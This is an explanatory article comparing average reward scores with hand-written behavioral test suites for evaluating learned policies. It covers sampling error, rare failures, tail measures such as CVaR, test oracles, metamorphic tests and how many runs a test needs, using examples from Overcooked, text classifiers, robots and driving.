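# Behavioral Test Suites and Average Scores as Ways of Judging Learned Policies

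## Learned policies and two ways of judging them

A policy is a rule that a system uses to choose its action in each situation. Programmers can write the rule by hand, as they do for a thermostat. A learned policy comes from training, in which an algorithm adjusts a mathematical function, now usually a neural network, until its choices match a set of examples or earn a high score through trial and error. The finished rule consists of thousands or billions of numbers rather than anything people can read, so they have to judge it mostly by watching what it does.

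People more often judge a policy by running it on many cases and averaging the outcomes into a single number, called an aggregate score. They can also write down particular situations, state what the policy should do in each, and check them one at a time. A situation together with its rule for passing is a behavioral test, and a collection of such tests, kept and run together, is a test suite. Researchers have written tests like these for programs that process language, agents that play games, and automated vehicles. The three fields use different words for much the same things, and the words are easiest to learn through a game.

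### A kitchen with two cooks

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked to study how well programs cooperate with people. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook for 20 timesteps (ticks of the game's clock), pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Both players earn 20 points for each soup served and no points for anything else. Dispensers supply unlimited onions and dishes.

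At every timestep a player can move up, down, left or right, do nothing, or "interact", whose effect depends on the square the player is facing. The original game has five kitchen layouts. In one, the cooks have so little room that they easily collide; in another, neither can serve a soup without the other's help. Researchers still use the game, and the experiments in *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025) run on all five layouts.

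The agent is the program that acts, and its environment is everything it acts upon. A state describes the environment at one moment. Here, that means where each cook stands, what each is holding, what is on the counters, and how far along each pot is. An action is one of the six options. The policy takes in the state and returns an action or a probability for each action. Textbooks write the probability of action a in state s as π(a|s). Some policies also take in the history of the game, which is useful when the other cook's habits are worth remembering.

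A reward is the number that the environment returns at each timestep. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines it as a function of the state and the action taken. In Overcooked, the reward is nearly always zero, with an occasional 20. An episode is one run of the policy from a starting state to an end. Carroll and colleagues ran theirs for 400 timesteps. In other tasks, episodes have no fixed length. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a conversation with a chatbot, whose length depends on the chatbot's choices and the user's replies.

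Adding up the rewards in an episode gives its total, so a pair of cooks that serves seven soups earns 140. Because chance enters into both the policy and its surroundings, one episode is weak evidence. The usual remedy is to run N episodes with totals G₁, G₂ and so on up to G_N, and to report

mean reward = (G₁ + G₂ + … + G_N) / N.

Carroll and colleagues averaged each trained agent's score over 100 episodes. The score an algorithm maximizes during training can differ a little from the one its developers report. Many algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor to encourage speed. In Murphy's example, the factor is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17.

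Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, follow the standard approach of treating the second cook as part of the environment once that partner's policy is fixed. The agent cannot see the partner's policy and can only infer it from what the partner does. Mean reward therefore depends on the partner as well as the agent, and the same agent may have different mean rewards with a copy of itself, a beginner, or someone who has left the keyboard. It also depends on the kitchen and the starting states, so a reported mean reward applies only to the evaluator's choice of all three.

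### Classifiers and cars

A text classifier sorts pieces of writing into categories. A sentiment classifier, for instance, might label a customer's message about an airline as positive, negative or neutral. Developers judge a classifier by its accuracy, which is the fraction of examples it labels correctly, using examples that people have already labeled.

Those examples should be held out, meaning that the training algorithm never had access to them. *Machine Learning in Production* (2025) explains that a model with enough freedom can memorize its training examples. It would then score perfectly on them but fail on inputs that differ only slightly. Careful developers keep two held-out sets, one for choosing between versions of the model and one that they ideally use only once, at the end. Even then, the score reliably predicts performance only if the held-out examples resemble the inputs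 the classifier will get in use, an assumption that often goes unstated. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), a paper on testing language systems, calls held-out accuracy the primary approach to evaluation in its field. Programs that write free text have no single right answer to match, but their developers can have people or other programs grade each output and average the grades.

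Accuracy can be treated as a mean reward. Each message becomes an episode with one timestep, in which the message is the state, the label is the action, and the reward is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward over all the messages is then exactly the accuracy. Murphy describes a general class of one-step problems like this, called contextual bandits, in which actions affect the reward but not which situation comes next. Conversely, a policy can be trained as a classifier. To build stand-ins for human players, Carroll and colleagues trained a model to predict, from the state of the kitchen, which of the six actions a person would take. They point out that this is an ordinary classification task.

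They also applied the idea of held-out data to the game. They split their recordings of human play into two parts and trained one imitation of a human on each. They used the first imitation as a training partner for their agents and kept the second for evaluation.

A policy still differs from a classifier in one way that matters for testing, which is that its own choices help to determine which states it will face. A classifier's mistakes do not change the next message it receives, but a cook who drops a dish in the wrong place then has to work around it. If a policy always clears the counters, its mean reward over a thousand episodes will contain almost no evidence about what it does in a cluttered kitchen, whereas a test can put it in a cluttered kitchen directly.

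Driving fits the same pattern as the kitchen. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) introduces reinforcement learning in terms that apply directly to a car, with a state that combines location, speed and direction, and actions that include acceleration and braking. Many other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians take the place of the second cook. Driving has no built-in score, so evaluators choose something to count, often crashes, and divide by the distance driven. Crashes per mile is an aggregate score like the others, except that lower is better. A real automated vehicle may combine several learned components with much hand-written code, but an external tester can treat the whole system as one policy, since it takes in sensor readings and outputs steering and braking.

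### Tests without a specification

Software engineers rarely judge a program by an average. For example, a function that takes a date and returns the next day's date would be wrong on only one or two of the 1,461 dates in a four-year cycle if it ignored leap years. It would be more than 99.8% accurate, but no programmer would accept it. A unit test catches the fault by calling the function with 28 February 2028 and checking that it returns 29 February.

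ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the foundation syllabus of an international body that certifies software testers, defines unit testing, or component testing, as testing components in isolation. The terms "black-box" and "white-box" instead describe where the tests come from. In black-box testing, the tester derives tests from the specification, which states what the program must do, and checks the program's behavior against it without using knowledge of its internal structure. In white-box testing, the tester derives tests from that structure and tries to exercise enough of it.

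Hand-written tests of learned policies borrow from both ideas, but neither fits perfectly. The term "unit" is awkward because a trained network seldom has parts that a tester could take out and try separately. Ribeiro and colleagues note that developers rarely build modern language models one component at a time, and they propose testing individual capabilities instead, such as handling negation. Knott and colleagues call their Overcooked tests unit tests, but each one isolates a situation and runs the complete policy in it. In the syllabus's terms, this is closer to system testing, which examines the behavior of an entire product.

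A more basic problem with the term "black-box" is that its definition calls for a specification as well as looking only at inputs and outputs. Looking only at inputs and outputs is easy enough with a neural network, but a learned policy has no specification. The date function has the calendar, which determines the correct output for every input. People often use machine learning because they cannot write such a specification for their task. No document, for example, assigns the correct sentiment to every possible English sentence. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, notes that a designer can describe fairly precisely what is wanted when the task is to pick out the image tiles that contain a traffic light, but that in many other tasks the designer's intentions are hard to put into precise, mathematical language.

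*Machine Learning in Production* concludes that developers evaluate how well a model fits a problem, not whether it meets a specification. One wrong answer from the date function proves that the function is faulty, but one wrong label from a sentiment classifier usually proves very little because developers expect some errors. The textbook advises against calling such an error a bug. Accepting some errors makes an average the natural measure, but it also leaves developers without a principled way to say that a particular error is unacceptable.

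Even in Overcooked, where the reward rule is short, complete and in writing, the rule defines only what counts as success. A cook standing empty-handed near a pot that still needs an onion could fetch either the onion or a dish for the finished soup. The reward of twenty points per soup doesn't directly determine which is better, because that depends on what the partner is about to do, and no document covers the partner. If the partner is already holding a dish, almost anyone watching would say the cook should get the onion. Knott and colleagues observe that either choice can be right if the partner's hands are empty.

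A person can write a test for the first of these cases, but writing one for the second would be harder or impossible. The same is true of language. Readers agree that "The food is not poor" is not a complaint, even though they could not state the general rule behind that judgment. Each test of this kind supplies a small part of the missing specification, and its authority depends on the judgment of whoever wrote it.

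### When the two disagree

Average scores and behavioral tests can rank two policies differently. In an invented example, one Overcooked policy averages 200 points over a thousand episodes with various partners and a second averages 180, but the second does better on a suite of forty hand-written tests. The first policy keeps waiting for a partner who has left the keyboard and stalls when a spare dish is lying on the counter, while the second handles both situations. Knott and colleagues found conflicts of this kind between tests and average reward.

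The two methods can disagree about which policy is better because they weight situations differently. The average weights each situation by how often it arose during the thousand episodes, so one that never arose does not count at all. The suite counts a situation because someone thought to test it, however often it comes up. The first policy may therefore really be better, with failures too rare to matter much. It may also be that the thousand episodes left out the sort of partner that real players are, in which case the 200 points are a poor forecast of how the policy will do with them. Or the tests may require moves that a good policy does not need to make.

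A developer cannot tell from either number which of these has happened. To find out, they have to know what information the mean score contains that no list of tests could supply, and what information the tests contain that is lost in averaging.

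## What an average score measures and what it hides

The mean reward over a thousand episodes is an estimate of the policy's expected return, which is the average total reward it would collect over an unlimited number of episodes in the same environment. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, define expected return as

J(π) = E[R(τ)],

where τ is an episode that the policy π produces, R(τ) is the episode's total reward, and E stands for an average that weights each possible episode by its probability. Nobody can compute J(π) exactly for a learned policy in a complicated environment, so evaluators sample episodes and accept some error.

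### Chance in the episodes and chance in training

The typical size of the error in an average score, called the standard error, is the standard deviation of the N episode totals divided by √N. If the totals in an Overcooked kitchen had a standard deviation of 60 points, 100 episodes would give a standard error of 6 points. Halving it would require 400 episodes.

The evaluator also has to estimate the standard deviation from the episodes at hand, and a rare disaster that has not happened yet adds nothing to it. Hoeffding's inequality is more cautious. It uses only a and b, the lowest and highest totals that an episode could possibly have. With confidence 1 − δ, the expected return is at least

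observed mean − (b − a) × √(ln(1/δ) / 2N).

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) applied this bound to policies that steer simulated robots. One policy averaged about 26 points over 10,000 episodes, but its guaranteed minimum was about −274. The range of possible totals was so wide that even 10,000 ordinary episodes could not rule out a few with very low totals.

Training also depends on chance. A random seed, the number that starts a program's random-number generator, affects the network's initial values and the actions the program tries, so training the same algorithm with a new seed gives a different policy. Tetteh and Fleming trained one standard algorithm three times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The mean return was 3,255, with a standard deviation of 2,757 across the three runs.

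Average scores taken over a few training runs can differ because of random seeds alone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports an experiment with ten training runs that differed only in their seeds. When the runs were split into two groups of five, the groups' average scores differed significantly (p = 0.0016).

Running more episodes does not reduce this variation, but running the training more often does. If runs of each algorithm have a standard deviation σ, detecting a true difference Δ between two algorithms takes about

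n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ² ≈ 16 × σ² / Δ²

runs of each. The constants correspond to a 5% risk of declaring a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning in the later stages of training AI models, gives the numbers for scores that vary by about 5 percentage points from run to run. Confirming a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per algorithm, and confirming a gain of 2 points takes about 99.

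In the lecture slides *Reliable evaluation in reinforcement learning*, Sigaud recommends at least 15 runs, roughly enough to detect a difference of one standard deviation. Many studies use fewer. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that 3 to 10 runs were usual, and Tetteh and Fleming still used three runs for most of their results.

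Which uncertainty matters depends on the claim. Showing that one algorithm is better than another takes many training runs, because results vary with the random seed. That variation doesn't matter to someone about to release a single trained policy, who needs many episodes of that policy instead.

### The weights inside the mean

To see what a mean contains, sort the episodes by the situation that arises in them, so that each episode belongs to exactly one group. If situation s arises in a fraction p(s) of episodes, and the policy averages v(s) points in those episodes, then

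J(π) = Σ p(s) × v(s),

where the sum runs over all situations. A failure that costs d points in a situation with frequency p lowers the mean by p × d, and only that product survives in the mean. Losing 100 points in one episode in a thousand has the same effect as losing a tenth of a point in every episode.

Suppose policy A scores 0 in the 0.1% of episodes where a certain situation arises and 100 in all the others, while policy B scores 99 in every episode. A's expected return is 0.999 × 100 + 0.001 × 0 = 99.9, and B's is 99. A is better by this measure, and it is in fact better if the points stand for soups or money. But if a score of 0 means that a robot has injured someone, most people would choose B.

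An evaluator may never find out that there is a choice to make. The chance that the situation never arises in 500 episodes is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. A then has 500 perfect scores, so even the estimated standard error is zero. If the situation does arise, it seldom changes the ranking. Each occurrence lowers A's mean by only 0.2 points, and A falls below B only after six occurrences, which happens in about one evaluation in 70,000.

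### What a clean record proves

A run of episodes without a failure is still evidence, and its strength is easy to work out. Let p now be the true failure rate. If the episodes are independent, the probability that n of them all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, an evaluator rules out any failure rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The borderline rate satisfies

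(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n runs without a failure, the evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

For policy A, 500 clean episodes show only that the failure rate is below about 0.6%, which is six times the true rate. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 clean runs, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is the first power of 0.99 below 0.05. Ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies the same bound to ordinary software and finds that ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion takes roughly three billion clean runs. For driving, the same arithmetic gives very large mileages.

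If some runs fail, evaluators can use the Clopper–Pearson method, which extends the same reasoning. With k failures in n runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is the rate at which k or fewer failures would be 5% likely. GS and colleagues used this method, with a slightly different confidence level, on a policy that drives a simulated car. The policy completed its task in all 10,000 episodes, which put its task failure rate below about 0.04%. But a clean record is evidence only about the kind of failure the evaluator counts, and in almost 20% of the same episodes the policy exceeded its safety budget, a limit on the total penalty for unsafe steps.

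### Equal scores from different behavior

Two policies can also have the same mean score and behave differently in every episode. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) state this formally in *Position*, a paper that calls for behavioral tests of AI agents. Let M(π) be a policy's score and φ(π) some property of its behavior that people care about, such as whether it can cope with a broken sensor. If M(π_A) = M(π_B) but φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B) for two policies, the score does not identify the property. Measuring the score more precisely cannot help, because the two scores are equal. Cherep and colleagues cite two studies of simulated robots.

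In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) took four algorithms whose policies can normally apply any amount of force at each joint and restricted the policies to full force in one direction or the other. On most tasks, which included walking, running and balancing, the restricted policies earned about as much reward as the ordinary ones. The ordinary policies often used extreme forces too.

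If the reward depends only on the robot's state, and the force has a proportional effect on how the state changes, the best policy nearly always uses the minimum or maximum allowed force. This is because the quantity it maximizes at each moment is a straight-line function of the force, and a straight line over an interval is highest at one end.

On a real robot, constant switching between extremes uses energy and wears out the machine, but most of these tasks did not penalize it. When Seyde and colleagues simulated faults by adding sensor noise, delays and stuck sensors, both kinds of policy also lost about the same share of their scores, so an evaluator would have had to look at the actions themselves to see the difference.

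In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) built a controller that ignores the robot's sensors. Each joint follows a repeating wave, and an optimizer chooses the size and timing of the waves in advance. The robot makes the same movements whatever happens to it. On a simulated four-legged robot, this controller averaged 1,235 points, against 1,241 for a simple learned policy that used the sensors. On a hopping robot it averaged 1,241, against 1,240 for a policy trained with an older deep-learning algorithm. SAC, the strongest algorithm in the comparison, scored much higher, averaging 4,514 and 4,039 on these two robots.

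When Raffin and colleagues then corrupted or disabled one sensor, the learned policies scored lower, but the waves were unaffected. Random pushes did disturb the waves, which cannot react to them. The largest difference appeared when the researchers trained SAC and the waves in simulation and transferred both to a real, cat-sized robot. In simulation, SAC's policy averaged 0.81 meters per second and the waves 0.55. On the real robot, the speeds were 0.04 for SAC's policy and 0.36 for the waves. SAC's policy issued rapid, jerky commands that worked in the simulator but not with real motors.

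Two policies with the same average score can also differ in how predictably they fail. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, studied AI agents that browse the web or handle customer requests. An agent that always solves the same 80 tasks out of 100 has the same success rate as one with an 80% chance of solving each task. People can learn which 20 tasks not to give the first agent, but they cannot predict which tasks the second will fail.

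To measure consistency, Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, computed the success rate p̂ on each, and averaged (2p̂ − 1)² over the tasks. With enough runs, the steady agent would score 1 and the erratic one 0.36. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found low consistency in all of them.

### The argument against relying on the mean

These cases support a general argument that a high mean is not enough reason to trust a policy. It has three premises:

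1. A mean weights each situation by its frequency in the evaluation episodes.
2. Situations arise with different frequencies when the policy is in use.
3. Some failures are rare and also much more serious than the points they cost.

The claim about weights follows from the formula for the mean. The claim about use depends on the case, but the gap can be very large. In one of the navigation tasks that GS and colleagues studied, the safest policy failed in about 3% of episodes under clean conditions. When they added the highest level of noise they tried to both its sensor readings and its actions, it failed in 68%. Real sensors may be better or worse than that, and the 3% figure doesn't show how much the failure rate depends on them.

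An average score can hide how serious failures are. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still score well on average.

One reply is that a reward is badly designed if it doesn't account for serious failures. If a failure is a thousand times worse than an ordinary loss, the designer can make its penalty a thousand times larger, and the mean will then weight it properly. This is the standard approach in decision theory, where a rational agent maximizes average utility, and in principle it works for policies A and B. They tie if A's failure scores −900 instead of 0, and B has the higher average if A's failure scores any lower.

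A penalty affects the estimate only if the failure occurs in the sample. If A's failure scored −10,000, its expected return would drop to 89.9, but it would still average 100 in 61% of evaluations with 500 episodes. The designer also has to anticipate the failure to assign it a penalty.

Penalties can also have side effects if the policy trains on the same reward used to evaluate it. When Seyde and colleagues penalized large or abrupt forces, the robots moved more smoothly, but on one task they did worse at the original goal. On tasks where rewards were hard to find, a penalty on force led ordinary policies to save effort and earn no reward. Developers can avoid these side effects by training with one reward and evaluating with another, but failures can still go unseen.

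Another reply is that evaluators can narrow the gap between evaluation and use by sampling their cases from real use. For a classifier of airline messages, last month's messages are a good sample of next month's. Sampling is harder for a policy whose choices affect the states it faces. Recordings of careful human drivers, for example, contain few of the awkward positions that a learned policy might get itself into. Rare situations are still rare in a perfectly representative sample, so the 3/n limit applies in full.

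The argument holds despite these replies, but it shows only that a policy with a high mean can still have a serious fault that seldom or never appeared in the sample. That possibility is a reason to look for such faults, but it doesn't justify preferring a policy with a lower mean before anyone has found one.

### Other ways to summarize the scores

Evaluators who want a single number can use the interquartile mean instead of the ordinary mean. It discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Agarwal and colleagues recommended it for comparing algorithms over many tasks, where a few very large scores can dominate an ordinary mean.

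Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. Researchers had usually compared such algorithms by their median scores. They found that reliable comparisons of medians took 50 to 100 runs, and that the interquartile mean gave much narrower margins of error from the same data. Researchers still use the interquartile mean, for example in *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

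The interquartile mean reduces the influence of lucky seeds and unusual tasks, but it is a poor measure of danger because it discards the worst quarter of the results. Each score that goes into it is also typically an average over many episodes, so a rare disaster may barely affect that score even before the trimming. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend publishing a performance profile, a curve showing the fraction of runs that exceeded each possible score, so that readers can see the low scores as well as the middle ones.

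A quantile marks a position in the sorted list of scores. If the 5% quantile of a policy's episode scores is 40, about one episode in twenty scores 40 or less. The quantile does not measure how far below 40 those scores fall. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) accounts for this by averaging the whole tail. CVaR at 10% is the mean score of the worst tenth of episodes.

Tetteh and Fleming illustrate CVaR with a policy that has a safety budget of 25 penalty points per episode. It incurs no penalty in 90 episodes out of 100 and a penalty of 100 in each of the other 10. Its mean penalty is 10, well within the budget, but its CVaR at 10%, the mean penalty over the worst 10% of episodes, is 100.

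They found the same pattern in trained policies. On the PointPush1 task, one method's policies had a mean penalty of 20, but their worst tenth of episodes averaged 204. In the experiments in *BCPPO* (2026), a paper on a training method that accounts for rare high penalties, 18 of 175 trained policies stayed within their penalty limit on average but exceeded it in the tail. Checking the tail would not have changed the verdict on the other 157.

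Applied to the true distributions of policies A and B, these summaries give different rankings:

| Summary of episode scores | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.9 | 99 |
| Interquartile mean | 100 | 99 |
| 5% quantile | 100 | 99 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 99 | 99 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 90 | 99 |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% | 0 | 99 |

The two policies have the same CVaR at 10%, because 99% of A's worst tenth is still perfect episodes. B scores higher only when the tail is narrower, so the evaluator needs some idea of how rare the failure is before choosing the width. With 500 episodes, the estimate of CVaR at 1% is the average of the five worst. In 61% of evaluations, all five of A's worst episodes would be perfect. CVaR gives more weight to the bad episodes in a sample, but it can't account for bad episodes missing from the sample.

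### What the mean does well

Developers often want weighting by frequency. Someone with forty known faults and time to fix five can use p × d to estimate how much harm each fault does in practice. A fault that looks alarming in a demonstration may matter less to users than a small delay in every episode.

The mean also reflects failures that nobody foresaw. Suppose a policy has fifty unforeseen faults, each of which reduces the score from 100 to 0 in a different 0.1% of episodes. An evaluation with 500 episodes would miss any particular fault 61% of the time, but it would contain about 25 failures in total, so the mean would be about 95 instead of 100. The evaluator would know that something was wrong without having written any tests, and could read through the failed episodes to find out what. This works only for faults that lower the reward. The robots that kept switching between full force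 in opposite directions lost almost no reward by doing so.

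## What counts as a behavioral test

Average scores cannot reveal a fault that does not reduce reward. To find one, a tester has to set up a situation in which the fault would appear and say in advance which behavior is wrong. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) define such a test exactly in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*.

Their test case is a pair, x = (s₀, key). The episode starts in the state s₀, and the key is a number that fixes every chance event in the simulator, such as where the next enemy appears. Running a policy π from x produces a trajectory, exec(x, π), which is the full record of states, actions and rewards. A testing criterion TC then turns the trajectory into 0 for a pass or 1 for a failure, so the oracle is

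O(x, π) = TC(exec(x, π)).

In their experiments, policies played small versions of four Atari games, and a policy failed a test if its game ended within ten steps.

The time limit here is ten steps, and every test needs a limit. Without one, a policy could never fail a test that requires a cook to serve a soup, because it might still serve the soup later. It could also never pass a test that forbids an action, because it might still take that action later.

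Betten and colleagues need only one run per test. They fix the random key and make each policy always take its most likely action, so a second run would be identical. But if a policy normally chooses its actions at random, the version tested is not quite the one its developers would release. A fixed key also tests only one sequence of random events. Testers who keep the randomness have to decide how many runs to do and how many may fail.

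A complete behavioral test consists of a starting situation, a way to run the policy from it, an oracle, a time limit, a number of runs, and the number of failures allowed. For a text classifier, most of these are trivial, and one run is enough if the classifier always gives the same message the same label.

### The oracle problem

The oracle is usually the hardest part to supply. According to *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023), papers on policy testing define a test case differently, but all their criteria depend on an oracle. For a date function, the tester can take the right answers from a calendar. But Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, point out that for most programs nobody knows the right outputs in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work. Software engineers call this the oracle problem.

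Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define an oracle as a partial function, so it may give no verdict on some behavior. They compare it with an imaginary ground truth that is always right. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything correct. An oracle that checks only whether a robot ends up holding an apple is unsound, because it will accept a robot that knocked over a glass on the way. One that accepts only a particular path to the apple is incomplete, because it will reject equally good paths.

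Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what a tester would point to if someone challenged the verdict. The answer might be a written requirement, an earlier version of the program, or a person's judgment. Knowing that a language model graded the output does not answer the question, because the model may have applied written criteria or only what it learned in training. Just over half of the 83 studies they reviewed reached verdicts without any specification. Hand-written tests of learned policies often have no specification either, only the designer's judgment.

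### Ways round the problem

The simplest solution is to choose a situation in which nobody doubts the right response. Ribeiro and colleagues expect a sentiment classifier to label "This was a good flight" as positive. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for an agent controlling a simulated spaceship that starts high above a planet with little fuel. The agent passes if it lands without crashing or running out of fuel. Because the oracle checks the outcome, the tester does not have to know which engine should fire at each moment.

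A tester needs to know even less to write an invariance test, which changes an irrelevant detail and requires the output to stay the same, whatever it was. Ribeiro and colleagues replaced "Cuba" with "Canada" in a message to an airline, which should not affect the message's sentiment. In *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026) changed a robot's instruction from "Pick the apple" to "Grab the apple" and required the robot to move in nearly the same way.

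Such tests work even when no person could supply the right answer. The chess program Leela Chess Zero plays far better than any human, so people cannot reliably check its evaluation of a single position. But rotating or mirroring a position without pawns cannot change who should win, so the evaluation should stay the same. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, rotated and mirrored 200,000 such positions. Leela's evaluation, which runs from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, shifted by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases. At least one evaluation in each of those cases must have been wrong, although the test does not show which.

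Sometimes the tester knows which way the output should change but not the exact result. If the tester adds "You are lame." to a message to an airline, the predicted sentiment should not become more positive. If the tester doubles the gravity in the spaceship simulation, the ship should use more thrust.

Other tests check a rule that the policy must never break. An airline's chatbot must never give one customer another's passport number, and an agent crossing a frozen lake must never fall into a hole. A tester can check rules like these in any episode, even one that nobody designed as a test. But a policy that does nothing useful can still obey many of these rules.

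Invariance tests and tests of direction are both metamorphic tests, meaning that they compare two runs instead of checking one against a known answer. Gross and colleagues write the general form as

r_i(x, y) ⇒ r_o(P(x), P(y)).

If inputs x and y are related by r_i, the program's outputs for them must be related by r_o. This condition is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. For example, a classifier that labels every message positive passes all the place-name tests, and adding an insult never makes its output more positive.

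The relation itself can also be wrong. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) treats the conditions under which a relation holds as part of its meaning, because a plausible change can be invalid for some inputs. For example, in the invented message "I landed in Denver and my bag landed in Denver," a program that replaces only the second "Denver" with "Boston" creates a complaint about lost luggage. A classifier that correctly labels the two messages differently would then fail the test.

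The tester also has to decide how similar two outputs must be. Valle and colleagues ran 9,320 pairs of tests on five models that control robot arms, and checked each changed run against a metamorphic relation. They counted 7,182 violations at their strictest tolerance, a difference of 0.1 meters between paths, and 2,300 at 0.3 meters. They had set the tolerances at roughly the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the differences in a preliminary analysis, so the choice of percentile largely determined the counts.

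The two kinds of oracle often flagged different failures. At the middle tolerance, 1,991 failures showed up only as broken relations, 1,776 only in the task check, and 2,519 in both. Two experts who watched videos of a sample found that the task check missed collisions and unstable movements, many of which the relations caught. But a broken relation may be harmless, since a different path can be just as good. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) avoids this problem for language-model agents by comparing end states. If two wordings of a request should produce the same booked meeting, the agent may take any steps that lead to it.

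### How many runs

If a policy or its environment acts partly at random, one pass may be luck. Christensen, Varshosaz and Pardo (2025), in *ProbTest*, built a testing tool that works out how many runs a test needs. The tester specifies p, the highest failure probability allowed, and ε, the acceptable risk of missing a policy that fails that often. The tool then finds the smallest number of runs k for which

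(1 − p)ᵏ + pᵏ < ε.

The left side is the probability that k runs at failure rate p all have the same result. The second term, the chance that every run fails, is negligible for small p. Dropping it leaves the earlier bound for clean records, so with ε at 5% the tool needs the same 299 runs for a failure rate limit of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The tool stops at the first failed run and marks the test as failed.

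Christensen and colleagues tried it on the frozen lake, a grid with holes in which the agent moves as intended only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. They tested two rules on the version with 16 squares. The agent must not fall into a hole within 100 steps, with a limit of 1%, and it must not take more than 100 steps to finish, with a limit of 0.1%. Both reaching the goal and falling into a hole count as finishing. They estimated the true failure rates from 100,000 runs:

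| Training episodes | Falls into a hole | Takes more than 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53.0% | 1.1% |
| 30 | 1.6% | 71.5% |
| 40 | 0.0% | 22.6% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The tool found a failure in at least 99 of 100 repetitions wherever the true rate exceeded the limit, even when the rate was only 0.2% and the limit was 0.1%. The table also shows why one rule is rarely enough. After 10 episodes of training, policies seldom ran out of time, partly because so many runs ended in a hole. After 40 episodes, they avoided the holes but often ran out of time.

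Failing the test is weaker evidence than passing it. A policy whose true failure rate is 0.05%, half the limit, still has a 78% chance of at least one failure in 2,995 runs. To have a 95% chance of passing, a policy needs a failure rate of about 1/58 of the limit. This strictness is reasonable if the policy must never fail. If a failure rate of up to 0.1% is acceptable, the tester can do more runs and allow a few failures. Allowing five failures in about 10,500 runs gives the same protection against bad policies, and the policy at half the limit passes 57% of the time instead of 22%.

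### Testing and proof

A test covers only the situation in which it starts, no matter how many runs it includes. Formal verification instead aims to prove mathematically that a system has some property in every situation in a defined set. Fluri and colleagues point out that one counterexample shows that a model is inconsistent, while proving consistency is hard for most properties.

The small frozen lake has only 16 squares and known chances of slipping, so a program called a probabilistic model checker could calculate the exact probability that a fixed policy falls into a hole. It would need a mathematical model of the lake and the policy. Christensen and colleagues note that such models are hard to obtain from real programs and often involve simplifications. A proof about the model applies to the real system only to the extent that the two match. A test runs the system itself, or at least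 runs it in its simulator, but doesn't show what happens in situations nobody tried.

### Borderline cases

When a situation has several reasonable responses, the oracle can accept all of them. For "The food is not poor", Ribeiro and colleagues accept either a positive or a neutral label. Judging the outcome instead of the action also helps, as in the spaceship test. Sometimes neither approach works, as when the Overcooked player chooses between an onion and a dish while the partner's hands are empty. If the designer cannot name any response that would be wrong, there is no oracle and therefore no test to score, though it may still be worth watching what the policy does.

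A situation that no policy could pass is also useless as a test. If the spaceship's engine is too weak for doubled gravity, we learn nothing about the policy from a crash. Betten and colleagues call a test solvable if O(x, π) = 0 for some policy π. Nobody can try every policy, so they kept only tests that at least one of a set of strong policies had passed. They confirmed about 40% to 90% of the tests from two automatic generators this way, depending on the game and the generator. They suspect that many of the others were impossible, though some may only have been very hard.

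Even a confirmed test can be unfair. With the key fixed, a policy might survive because it happened to step left just before an enemy appeared on the right. The test is then solvable by the formal definition, although no policy could have predicted the enemy. Running the test from the same starting state with many keys would expose this.

A benchmark of ten thousand questions with an answer key fits the formula, since each question is a situation and the key is the oracle. But if the questions are a random sample of users' messages, nobody chose any of them to examine a particular behavior, and the average score is the result that matters. The boundary is not sharp. Ribeiro and colleagues compare their simplest tests to small, focused datasets, and the benchmark's questions about negation, scored separately, would be very similar to one of those tests.

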